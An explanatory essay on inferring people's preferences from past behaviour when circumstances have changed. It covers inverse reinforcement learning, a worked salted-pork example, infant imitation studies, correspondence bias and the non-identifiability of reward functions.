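# Inferring what people wanted from behaviour in circumstances that no longer hold

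## When does behaviour show what people wanted, and when only what they had to do?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to infer what people wanted from records of what they did, such as account books, tax rolls, recipes, medical notes and, more recently, clicks. In machine learning, the main method for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program takes in observed behaviour and returns a numerical description of wishes that would explain it. But behaviour also depends on circumstances, meaning everything outside a person's wishes that shaped the act: the available options, the effects of each action, the rules and penalties in force, and what the person knew. When circumstances change, people may act differently even if they want the same things as before. Anyone applying a program trained on the old records then needs to know how much of the old behaviour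 came from wishes and how much from circumstances, and few records distinguish the two.

### Basic terms

A demonstration is a record of what a person (the demonstrator) did in a situation, which a machine (the learner) is meant to learn from. The word comes from robotics, where an expert often performs a task to teach the robot, but it also covers a household book whose writer did not intend to teach anyone.

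To describe acting over time, researchers mostly use a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, starting probabilities for the states, and three further parts. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward function $R$ is the formal stand-in for a person's wishes: a number for each step, higher when the person wants that step more. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a whole course of events is worth

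$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

For a driver, the states are positions and speeds, the actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, and the dynamics are how the car responds. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

A learner can at best observe a person's policy, not their reward function. To infer the reward function, it needs a behavioural model, a function that takes a reward function and returns the policy a person with those wishes would follow. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts this function. The behavioural model includes the dynamics, and the same reward function yields a different policy under different dynamics. If the dynamics have changed since the person acted, a learner that assumes the current ones inverts the wrong function.

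The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with behavioural cloning, a simpler method that learns a policy directly from demonstrations without inferring what people wanted. IRL learns a reward function and can then plan afresh under current dynamics, but the reward function is ambiguous because several can lead to the same best policy. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate people from using it to learn what they cared about. A false account of people's wishes is acceptable when the goal is imitation, provided the imitation improves, but not when the goal is to understand them. Records from circumstances that no longer hold require that understanding, because the setting in which imitation would have worked is gone.

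### Four ways circumstances enter an act

An act is evidence only about how the chosen option compares with the others in the choice set, the options the person could choose from. According to The Henry Ford's *1913 Ford Model T Touring Car*, a museum catalogue entry, 1913 was the last year for colours other than black until 1926. A learner that counted the black Fords of 1920 and assumed buyers had a modern range of colours would conclude that Americans of the time strongly preferred black. A purchase in 1920 shows that the buyer preferred a black Ford to some other make, a horse or keeping the money, but it is almost no evidence about whether they preferred black to green.

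A person's choice set can also exclude available options that they didn't notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with a cheaper, fuller packet infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

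The effects of an action can also change while the wish behind it stays the same. Before antilock brakes, driver training often included the instruction to pump the pedal so that the wheels would not lock, as Carr, Barnes and Crimeni note in *Lay Driver Technique for Crash Avoidance Brake Application* (2014). Antilock brakes do the pumping themselves, up to 15 times a second. In *Antilock Braking Systems* (1996), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration therefore told motorists not to pump the pedal in a car that has them, because pumping defeats or weakens the system. Drivers of both kinds of car want to stop without skidding, but they now need to do the opposite of what they were once taught. Carr and colleagues also reanalysed 245 of the agency's crash-avoidance test runs and found that drivers typically just pressed the pedal to get the deceleration they wanted. That does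 not show how people drove in 1970, but it is a reason to be wary of treating a driving manual as a record of what drivers did.

Records of the British window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851, show unusually clearly how rules and penalties affected behaviour. From 1747, the occupier of a house with nine or fewer windows paid no window tax, but with ten windows the occupier paid sixpence on every one, so the tenth window cost five shillings in tax. For *The Window Tax* (2014), Schwab and Oates collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 493 homes, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Of these homes, 18.9% had exactly nine windows, while 4.3% had eight and 4.3% had ten. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses from the next few years, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in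 other counties, so region may account for some of the difference, but regional taste is unlikely to explain a spike just below the new threshold.

Schwab and Oates also fitted a simulation to the earlier data to estimate what people would have chosen without the tax. With the tax, 21.9% of the simulated households choose nine windows. Only 5.5% would have chosen nine anyway, and the other 16.4% wanted more. So, if the simulation is roughly right, about one in four nine-window households had the number it wanted, and a learner with only the window counts could not tell which ones.

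Beliefs are the least visible of the four. On 14 December 1799 George Washington woke feverish and short of breath, and told his overseer to bleed him. The National Library of Medicine explains that bloodletting rested on the belief that too much blood, phlegm and bile caused fever and inflammation; Washington lost about half his blood volume in that last illness. He wanted to recover, and only that belief explains why he asked to be bled. Beliefs can also differ between neighbours who face the same options and rules. *The Open Body Closed*, a study of nineteenth-century Swedish medicine, traces how doctors turned against bleeding from the middle of the century, while one provincial doctor complained that peasants would still "bleed themselves for every little thing". Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who walks to a café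 that has already closed. If the learner assumes that the person knew it was closed, it must attribute the trip to something else, such as a fondness for walks.

These four categories overlap. A fine, for example, is also one of the effects of an action. In a Markov decision process, the options are the actions available in a state, the effects are the dynamics, a penalty can be a cost attached to a step, and a belief is the demonstrator's own picture of the states and dynamics, right or wrong. Where the modeller puts a penalty still matters. If the window tax is included in the reward function, the learner will wrongly infer that people disliked daylight, and will continue to brick up windows after the tax's repeal in 1851.

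### The salted pork

In a simple example, a family without a refrigerator slaughters a pig and salts the pork. The learner has only this one demonstration and considers two hypotheses about what the family likes to eat. The figures here and in the calculation are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reward for eating | Hypothesis 1: likes salt | Hypothesis 2: likes fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Salted pork | 10 | 6 |
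| Fresh pork | 6 | 10 |
| Spoiled pork | 0 | 0 |

Salted pork keeps. Unsalted pork spoiled with probability 0.9 in the old kitchen, but with a refrigerator the probability is 0.05. The learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half.

It also needs a behavioural model. The common choice is to treat the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are more likely, in proportion to the exponential of their value. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, somewhat simplified, the probability of choosing option $c$ from choice set $\mathcal{C}$ is

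$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[r(c)])}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[r(c')])},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r(c)]$ is the expected reward of the option and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost never errs. The pork example uses $\beta = 1$, which is the same as a temperature of 1. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice: nobody showed the family a menu, but the family could have left the meat unsalted, and the learner has to supply that alternative itself.

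In the old kitchen, leaving the meat unsalted is worth $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$ to a family that prefers salted meat and $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ to one that prefers fresh. Salting is worth 10 to the first family and 6 to the second, so both should salt, and both almost certainly will. With a refrigerator, leaving the meat unsalted is worth $0.95 \times 6 = 5.7$ to the first and $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ to the second, so only the family that prefers salted meat should still salt it.

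| Kitchen the learner assumes | Chance of salting if the family likes salt | Chance of salting if the family likes fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Old (0.9 spoils) | $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{0.6}) = 0.9999$ | $e^{6}/(e^{6}+e^{1}) = 0.9933$ |
| Today's (0.05 spoils) | $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{5.7}) = 0.987$ | $e^{6}/(e^{6}+e^{9.5}) = 0.029$ |

Bayes' rule turns these into a verdict on the hypotheses. Since the prior odds are even, the halves cancel, and the probability that the family likes salt is the left-hand figure divided by the sum of both figures in the row. For a learner that knows the old kitchen,

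$$P(\text{likes salt} \mid \text{salted}) = \frac{0.9999}{0.9999 + 0.9933} \approx 0.50.$$

For a learner that assumes today's kitchen,

$$P(\text{likes salt} \mid \text{salted}) = \frac{0.987}{0.987 + 0.029} \approx 0.97.$$

The two learners have the same record, prior and model of choice, and differ only in how likely they think unsalted meat is to go bad. The learner with the right estimate gets almost no evidence about the family's tastes from the salting, because a family would have salted its meat whether or not it liked the flavour. The other learner treats the salting as strong evidence of a taste the family may never have had.

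### Copying the act, or serving the wish

If the family gets a refrigerator, a behavioural cloner will still salt the next pig's meat, because that is what people did with pork. If the family likes its meat fresh, salting yields 6, while leaving the pork alone would have yielded 9.5 on average. An IRL system that had somehow learned the family's taste for fresh meat would have salted the pork before the family had a refrigerator, when salting yielded 6 and leaving it alone yielded 1. With the same reward function, it would stop salting afterwards.

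After one act of salting, the learner that correctly accounts for the old kitchen is still at about even odds on what the family wanted. If it had to decide at once, it would narrowly choose to salt, for an expected result of 8 against 7.6. Knowing about the old kitchen helps because the learner can tell how little it knows. Asking the family first would raise its expected result by about 1.7. The learner that assumed today's kitchen estimates that asking would add only about 0.1, so it will probably not ask.

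That mistake is nearly standard practice. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* that almost all IRL algorithms assume the demonstrator acted in the same environment in which the learner trains. Their example is an autonomous car that learns from an expert driving another car with different technical characteristics. They set up two Markov decision processes with the same reward function but different dynamics. They attach rewards to states and not to actions, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics. In the kitchen example, this means attaching rewards to what the family eats and not to the act of salting.

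This distinction matters in practice for AI systems trained on human records. Steinhardt and Evans list videos, history books and literature as possible sources of data about human preferences. They explain that these sources are hard to use because how actions change the world is unknown, and the data don't separate the state of the world from the action taken in it. They consider it hard even to use the way people drove in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car, though the task is nominally the same. A system that predicts old behaviour well can still be wrong about what people wanted and about present conditions, and its score on the old records won't reveal either error.

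The choice model may also be wrong, even when the learner models the kitchen correctly. Boltzmann-rational choice treats every departure from the best option as random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object that people make systematic mistakes because of persistent false beliefs or temptation. For example, it is easy to predict that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will smoke again, and easy to misread this as what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the Boltzmann model does not describe a person who is still finding out what is worth having unless one also assumes that the person's estimates improve over time. These objections don't help a learner that has the wrong model of the kitchen, but they do mean that the 50% and the 97% are only as reliable as the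 choice rule they depend on.

### Means and ends

The two hypotheses reflect an older distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) illustrates it with Miriam, who values getting a flu vaccine only because it lowers her chance of flu. The paper also quotes David Hume on where such reasons end. A man exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain.

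De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself and each impact term is the difference it makes, by the person's own lights, to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. Applied to the pork, salting has no worth of its own under either hypothesis, so all its value comes through the impact term. For the family that likes fresh meat this was $6 - 1 = 5$ in the old kitchen and is $6 - 9.5 = -3.5$ now. For the family that likes salt it has fallen from 9.4 to 4.3 but is still positive, because salting also produces a flavour that no refrigerator supplies.

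De Font-Reaulx worries that an IRL system that observes Miriam getting her injection will infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and will have no way to work out that she wants to avoid flu. This risk is real, but it depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. If the dynamics include the vaccine's effect on the chance of flu, the learner can at least consider the hypothesis that she wants to avoid flu. If the modeller leaves that effect out, the learner can attach a reward only to the vaccine, and will recommend the injection to Miriam even after the flu has died out.

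How far to follow the chain of reasons behind a behaviour is a matter of judgement. "Wants salted pork" holds up badly when kitchens change, and "wants meat that is safe to eat" holds up better. "Wants to be fed through the winter" would still be true if people stopped keeping pigs, but it gives little guidance on what to cook. The reasons can also change over time: a family that starts salting its meat only to preserve it may, after thirty winters, find fresh pork bland.

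## How do people tell a forced act from a chosen one?

A visitor to the old kitchen would probably have guessed that the family salted its pork to stop it spoiling, and concluded little about the family's taste. People often allow for circumstances like this without being asked. A machine-learning project could use this skill by paying labellers, who annotate the data a program learns from, to say what the demonstrator in each old record seems to have wanted. Whether that works depends on how well people separate wishes from circumstances, which psychologists have studied in infants, children and adults.

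### The lamp and the blanket

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a lamp with his forehead. A week later about two-thirds of them did the same, although touching the lamp by hand would have been easier. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the demonstration with an adult who pretended to be cold and put on a blanket before touching the lamp with her forehead. One group of infants saw her with the blanket hanging loosely and her hands free on the table, while the other saw her holding the blanket closed with both hands. The infants' own hands were free when their turn came, and 69% of the first group used their heads, compared with 21% of the second. All the infants also used their hands at some point.

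Gergely, Bekkering and Király called this "rational imitation". On their reading, infants expect people to reach a goal by the most efficient means their circumstances allow. An adult holding a blanket has a good reason to use her head, but that reason doesn't apply to an infant with free hands. If the adult's hands are free and she still uses her head, the infant infers that doing so has some advantage and tries it. A behavioural cloner trained on either demonstration would have copied the forehead touch.

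Two of the three experimenters later found a flaw in this explanation. Király, Csibra and Gergely point out in *Beyond rational imitation* that no result could have refuted it as it stood, because it counted both outcomes as evidence for the same principle. Infants who don't copy are treated as rational, and so are infants who do, on the grounds that they are responding to a reason nobody can see.

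### Other explanations of the same result

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first replicated the effect. 10 of 14 infants (71.4%) copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 (28.6%) did when the hands were occupied. But the researchers suspected that the strange sight of an adult tightly wrapped in a blanket from the shoulders down might have distracted infants from what the head was doing.

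In an added condition, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket five minutes earlier, at the start of the warm-up, and played ball with the infant by kicking. Her hands were as occupied as before, and the infants had longer to notice it. If they were reasoning about her constraints, few should have copied her, but 11 of 15 (73.3%) did. In another condition, the adult's hands were free but she put two red smiley faces on the table, and 8 of 15 infants (53.3%) copied her. That rate is between the two original figures and does not differ significantly from either, so the evidence for distraction comes mostly from the familiar-blanket condition.

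Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a different cause, motor resonance, in which seeing an action activates an infant's motor system more strongly if the infant could perform it in the same way. Infants who bend down to a lamp support themselves with their hands on the table, as the adult did when her hands were free. Paulus and colleagues found that infants also copied her often when she rested each hand on a ball on the table. They copied her less when she held her hands in the air, or when a large button fastened the blanket and her free hands hung underneath it.

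The button condition seems hard for rational imitation to explain, because the adult could have used her hands. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that infants who can't see a person's hands may assume they are busy, and may not know what a button does. Beisert and colleagues note that motor resonance also has trouble explaining the result with the familiar blanket, where infants copied the adult even though her posture did not match theirs.

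Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, also argues that the original reading credits infants with abilities they don't have. Infants would need to judge what another person can do, relate that person's body parts to their own, and consider what the person could have done instead. When an adult put a sticker on someone else's body, 20-month-olds put one on the matching part of their own body only about 20% of the time. Three- and four-year-olds watched a ball roll out of one end of a forked tube and were then asked whether it could have gone elsewhere. They answered correctly in 66% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. However, these tasks require deliberate answers, and infants might respond to a constraint long before they can answer a question about it.

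Király and colleagues' own revision gives teaching a larger role. They showed the demonstration to 69 infants. The adult called some of them by name and made eye contact, and ignored the others, who watched from a play area. Only the infants she addressed copied the head touch more often when her hands were free than when they were occupied. Király and colleagues conclude that infants take a demonstration addressed to them as a lesson in how one is supposed to use the lamp, and leave out whatever the adult's constraints already explain. The blanket and the postures were the same in both settings, which counts against distraction and motor resonance as complete explanations. But the revision doesn't explain the result with the familiar blanket either, because that adult also addressed the infants and had her hands occupied.

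Three studies from 2017 differ on whether the effect is reliable. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model's constraints*, showed 82 infants two odd actions, pressing a device with the forehead and sitting on one. Each infant saw one action with the adult's hands free and the other with her hands occupied. In the first pair of trials, infants copied in 21% of trials when her hands were free and in 4% when they were occupied. Over the whole session, the difference appeared only among infants who began with a device that lit up; among those who began with one that played a melody, the figures were 13.3% and 11.7%. Copying also tended to increase at the second demonstration in both conditions. The distraction account predicts an increase only when the hands are occupied, and the rational accounts predict no increase in that condition.

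Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference between conditions in 63 children. The adult in their study did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may have had no reason to think she needed the blanket. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants, who looked at the head touch about equally in both conditions. This would be stronger evidence against distraction if the infants had also shown the difference in copying that distraction is supposed to explain.

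| Experiment with the lamp | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 2002 | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | not tested | 73.3% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses infant | 64.7% | 23.5% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46.2% | 45.9% |

The groups were small, mostly 13 to 20 infants, and nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis or large multi-laboratory replication of the head-touch effect. But a related task gives the same pattern. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues had an adult move a toy animal to its destination in a particular way, either because a barrier blocked the direct route or for no visible reason. Infants copied the particular movement more when there was no barrier. So infants' copying probably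 responds to a demonstrator's circumstances in some settings, but it is poor evidence that they work out what the demonstrator was free to do.

### Inferring a liking from the options

Experiments that ask children directly what somebody likes are easier to interpret. In one, by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box in front of three- and four-year-olds. The box held only red discs for one group of children, half discs and half blue flowers for another, and only 18% discs for a third. The children then had to give Squirrel the toy he liked, choosing twice from a disc, a flower and a new toy.

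Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain the results with a model that economists use to infer consumers' preferences. It assumes that children apply the Boltzmann-rational choice rule to the puppet and then use Bayes' rule to work back to its likings. If a fraction $p$ of the toys in the box are discs, and discs and flowers are worth $u_d$ and $u_f$ to Squirrel, the choice rule gives

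$$P(\text{disc}) = \frac{p\,e^{u_d}}{p\,e^{u_d} + (1-p)\,e^{u_f}}.$$

When $p = 1$ this equals 1 whatever Squirrel likes, so taking five discs is no evidence of its preferences. When discs are rare, an indifferent Squirrel would hardly ever take five in a row. The table compares an indifferent Squirrel with one that values a disc 3 units more than a flower, a figure chosen here for illustration.

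| Discs in the box | Chance of five discs if indifferent | Chance of five discs if keen | How far the evidence favours "keen" | Discs given by children, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.78 | 25 to 1 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.36 | about 1,900 to 1 | 1.67 |

The children's answers follow the order the model predicts. They picked the disc slightly more than chance (0.67 out of 2) even when the box held nothing else. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but Lucas and colleagues sensibly suggest that it arose because Squirrel didn't have to take anything. They found that the model fit better when its choice set included leaving the toys alone, and they predict that the children's leaning towards the disc would disappear if it were clear that Squirrel had to take something. Similarly, buying a black Ford in 1920 showed that the buyer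 wanted the car more than the money only because nobody had to buy one.

Younger children can also take the options into account. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds watched an adult pick a boring toy six times. The infants later offered the adult a boring toy in 44% of cases when exciting toys had been available and outnumbered the boring ones, compared with 9% when there had been only boring toys.

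People may start from their own tastes when they infer what someone else wanted. In a study by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of what 14-month-olds offered and 69% of what 18-month-olds offered. Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger infants' response could be reasonable, because the simpler hypothesis that everyone likes the same things explains a few observations well enough, and assuming that people differ becomes worthwhile only as disagreements accumulate. Similarly, a labeller who has read very little from a period may assume that people then had present-day tastes.

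### Inferring a liking from the cost

People also learn from what others are willing to put up with. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call the underlying intuitive theory the naive utility calculus. It holds that observers expect people to choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting its cost:

$$U(a) = R(a) - C(a),$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward of what action $a$ achieves and $C(a)$ is its cost to the person acting. If someone chooses $a$ when $b$ was possible, it follows that

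$$R(a) - R(b) \geq C(a) - C(b).$$

Choosing the more expensive of two options shows that a person valued it more, by at least the difference in cost, while choosing the cheaper one shows only that they didn't value the other by more than that difference. For example, a Ludlow householder who paid five shillings in tax for a tenth window in 1750 must have thought it worth at least that much. A neighbour who stopped at nine may still have loved daylight, but didn't value a tenth window at more than five shillings plus the cost of making it.

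The formula also reproduces the reasoning attributed to infants in the rational imitation account. Bending down to touch a lamp with the head takes more effort than reaching for it, so an adult who does this with her hands free must be getting something extra from using her head. If she is clutching a blanket, she would lose some warmth by reaching for the lamp. Using her head may then be the better option even without an extra reward.

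Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, cite evidence that 10-month-olds infer how much a character values a goal from how steep a hill it will climb to reach it. Their own experiments test whether toddlers also consider effort when they judge helpers. Toddlers aged 16 months watched an animation of two circles trying to push boulders up hills, one sloping at 15 degrees and the other at 60. Both circles had already managed a slope of 37.5 degrees, so the one on the gentle hill hardly needed help. One helper assisted on the steep hill and another on the gentle hill. When offered paper versions of the two helpers, 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the one that had helped on the steep hill.

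Toddlers' reaching for a paper shape is indirect evidence of what they understand, because they might simply have liked the stronger-looking character. Woo and colleagues ran further experiments partly to address this. In one, the two hills were alike but one circle had proved weaker, and toddlers looked longer at the helper who assisted the weaker circle. They seem to have considered how hard the task was for that particular circle. Someone judging an old record also has to consider how hard an act was for the person who did it. Fetching water from a well half a mile away was a different burden for a farm servant in 1800 than it would be for a labeller today.

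### When observers give the person too much credit

Adults nevertheless often underrate how much circumstances affect behaviour, a tendency psychologists call the correspondence bias. In the best-known demonstration, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba. Some students were told that the writers had chosen their side, others that an instructor had assigned it. Even students who were told the side was assigned thought, on average, that the writer of a pro-Castro essay favoured Castro more than the writer of an anti-Castro essay did.

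Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul (2015) replied that it can be rational to infer a writer's beliefs from an assigned essay if readers don't know how strongly the assignment influenced the writer. An assignment might lead nearly everyone to write a persuasive essay, or unwilling writers might produce something half-hearted. A reader who considers both possible should take a persuasive essay as some evidence that the writer believed it.

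The pork example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a labeller knows that the family salted its pork but not whether it had a refrigerator, and gives the two kitchens even odds. Averaging over the kitchens, a family that likes salt would salt with probability 0.993, and one that likes fresh meat with probability 0.511. The labeller should then conclude that the family likes salt with probability

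$$\frac{0.993}{0.993 + 0.511} \approx 0.66.$$

A labeller who knew that the family had the old kitchen would have stayed at about 0.50. The first labeller reasoned correctly, but if all the families in the records had old kitchens, the labels will still overstate how many of them liked salt.

Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, make a similar criticism of the classic experiments. In one, observers watched a quiz in which one player made up the questions and another tried to answer them. The observers rated the questioner as more knowledgeable, but nobody had told them how many questions an average player could answer, so they couldn't tell how much of an advantage the questioner's role gave. Swift and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that supplied this kind of information.

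In one experiment, 23 admissions staff at a selective American university assessed nine invented applicants to a business school. Each application showed the applicant's grade average, the average at the applicant's college and the difference between the two. The college averages were about 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6. Because the instructions said that the colleges were of similar quality and selectivity, a fair reader would have judged applicants by the difference. But the staff admitted 72% of applicants from the colleges with high grades and 12% of those from the colleges with low grades, although both groups had done equally well relative to their classmates. An applicant 0.3 points above average at a strict college had a 26% chance of admission, compared with 30% for one 0.3 points below average at a lenient college.

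Uncertainty about the strength of the situation can't easily explain this, because the staff could see the college's average. Swift and colleagues allow that some may have assumed from experience that colleges with higher grades have better students, whatever the instructions said. But when the staff were asked how important a college's average is compared with the applicant's own, their typical answer was close to "equally important", so they apparently knew the rule they should have applied but didn't apply it.

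### What this means for labelling old behaviour

None of these experiments involved labelling data for a machine, so applying them to labellers is an extrapolation. Labellers do seem to need to know the circumstances, since without that knowledge even a reasonable labeller will read too much into a forced act. The admissions experiment suggests that supplying the circumstances may not be enough. Hiring more labellers might not help either, because averaging removes errors that differ between people, and the admissions staff as a group erred in one direction. If labellers shared a bias like this, a learner that treated their labels as accurate would become more confident in the same mistake as the number of labels grew.

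A more promising approach is to ask people for the parts of the judgement and let the program do the subtraction. A project could ask what else the family could have done with the pork, how likely each option was to fail, and what the family knew about each one, rather than what the family wanted. The children in the squirrel experiment had the options in a box in front of them, but a labeller has to reconstruct them and may get them wrong. These errors are easier to find than errors about what the family wanted, because they can be checked against other evidence. A food historian can check how fast unsalted pork spoiled in an unheated larder in November without judging whether the family liked salt.

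## Can wishes be read from behaviour in a single setting?

Even if the food historian gets everything right, the learner can't work out what the family wanted from its behaviour in the old kitchen alone. The learner may know exactly how often unsalted pork spoiled there, what else the family could have done and what the family believed, but many reward functions still predict exactly the same behaviour. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of watching the family deal with pigs in that kitchen will determine it. Much of this ambiguity makes no difference while the kitchen stays the same, but it can matter a great deal once the family buys a refrigerator.

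### Indifference and other explanations

Computer scientists have known about the problem since the paper that introduced IRL in its modern form. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal when the dynamics are known and the person never errs. Let $R$ list the reward of every state, let the matrix $P_a$ hold the dynamics of action $a$, and suppose the person always takes action $a_1$. In the version given by The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

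$$P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V \text{ in every state, where } V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Here $V$ is the value of each state to someone who keeps taking $a_1$. If $a_1$ leads to at least as much value as $a$ from every state, the person never gains by departing from it. For the family in the old kitchen, where unsalted pork stays fresh one time in ten, the condition shrinks to

$$R(\text{salted}) \geq 0.1\,R(\text{fresh}) + 0.9\,R(\text{spoiled}).$$

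This is one inequality with three unknowns. The family that likes fresh pork satisfies it (6 against 1), and so does the family that likes salt (10 against 0.6). A family that gets 7 from salted, fresh and spoiled pork alike also satisfies it, because every policy is optimal when the reward is constant.

Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can rule out the constant reward. Someone who doesn't care what happens may do anything, including what a person with strong wishes would do, so a learner that always recognised indifference would have to misjudge the person with strong wishes. Amin and Singh don't require a learner to recognise indifference, or to choose between rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant, such as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because these are the same wishes in different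 units. But liking salt and liking fresh meat are different wishes, and both satisfy the inequality.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell proposed a rule that favours rewards that make the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible. The rule limits the size of the rewards and subtracts a penalty for large ones. In the old kitchen, with rewards limited to between −10 and 10 and no penalty, it gives 10 for salted pork and −10 for both fresh and spoiled. A moderate penalty moves fresh pork to 0. Either way, the family appears to love salted pork and get no pleasure from fresh, because those wishes make salting the clearest possible choice. If circumstances forced people to do something, a rule like this will tend to make them look enthusiastic about it.

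### What occasional exceptions add

Behaviour reveals more about what people want if they sometimes err than if they never do. Under the Boltzmann-rational choice rule, an indifferent family would salt only half its pigs, so the learner can rule out the constant reward. The learner can also measure how much better salting was. The family that likes fresh meat salts about 9,933 pigs in 10,000, and the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.9933/0.0067)$, is about 5, the difference between the rewards for salting (6) and not salting (1). The family that likes salt would leave fewer than one pig in 10,000 unsalted, so with unlimited data the learner could tell the two families apart.

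This is a lot to conclude from 67 unsalted pigs, and it depends on taking the choice rule literally. If the family that likes salt were about half as careful ($\beta = 0.53$ instead of 1), it would leave just as many pigs unsalted as the other family. The learner would need information about how careful each family was before it could use the unsalted pigs as evidence of taste.

Even a learner that knows this can't finish the job. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open. They assume a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices, weighted by $\lambda$. This leads to the same exponential rule, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$, except that the person's estimate of the future allows for their own later randomness. Such a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability that satisfies

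$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - v(s),$$

where $T$ stands for the dynamics and $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, counting everything that may follow. The learner can observe the left side. On the right it knows neither the immediate reward $r$ nor the values $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that it can pick any numbers whatever for $v$, and the reward

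$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

will then explain the policy perfectly, with $v$ as its true value function. The amount of freedom follows from a count. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state.

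In the kitchen, the free numbers are the values the family places on having raw, salted, fresh or spoiled pork. Each choice of values implies a different attitude to the work of salting. The families below behave identically in the old kitchen (with $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting).

| Family | Eating salted / fresh / spoiled pork | Reward for the act of salting, compared with not salting | Salts in the old kitchen | Salts with a refrigerator |
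|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes fresh pork | 6 / 10 / 0 | 0 | 99.3% | 2.9% |
| Likes salted pork, dislikes the work | 10 / 6 / 0 | −4.4 | 99.3% | 47.5% |
| Likes salting, doesn't care what it eats | 0 / 0 / 0 | +5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Algorithms can easily end up with the family in the last row, absurd as it looks. If every $v$ is zero, the formula reduces to $r = \lambda \log \pi$, so the "wish" is the logarithm of how often the person did the thing. A program that plans with this reward repeats the old behaviour in any kitchen, so it is effectively a behavioural cloner. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator, which amounts to the same choice of $v$.

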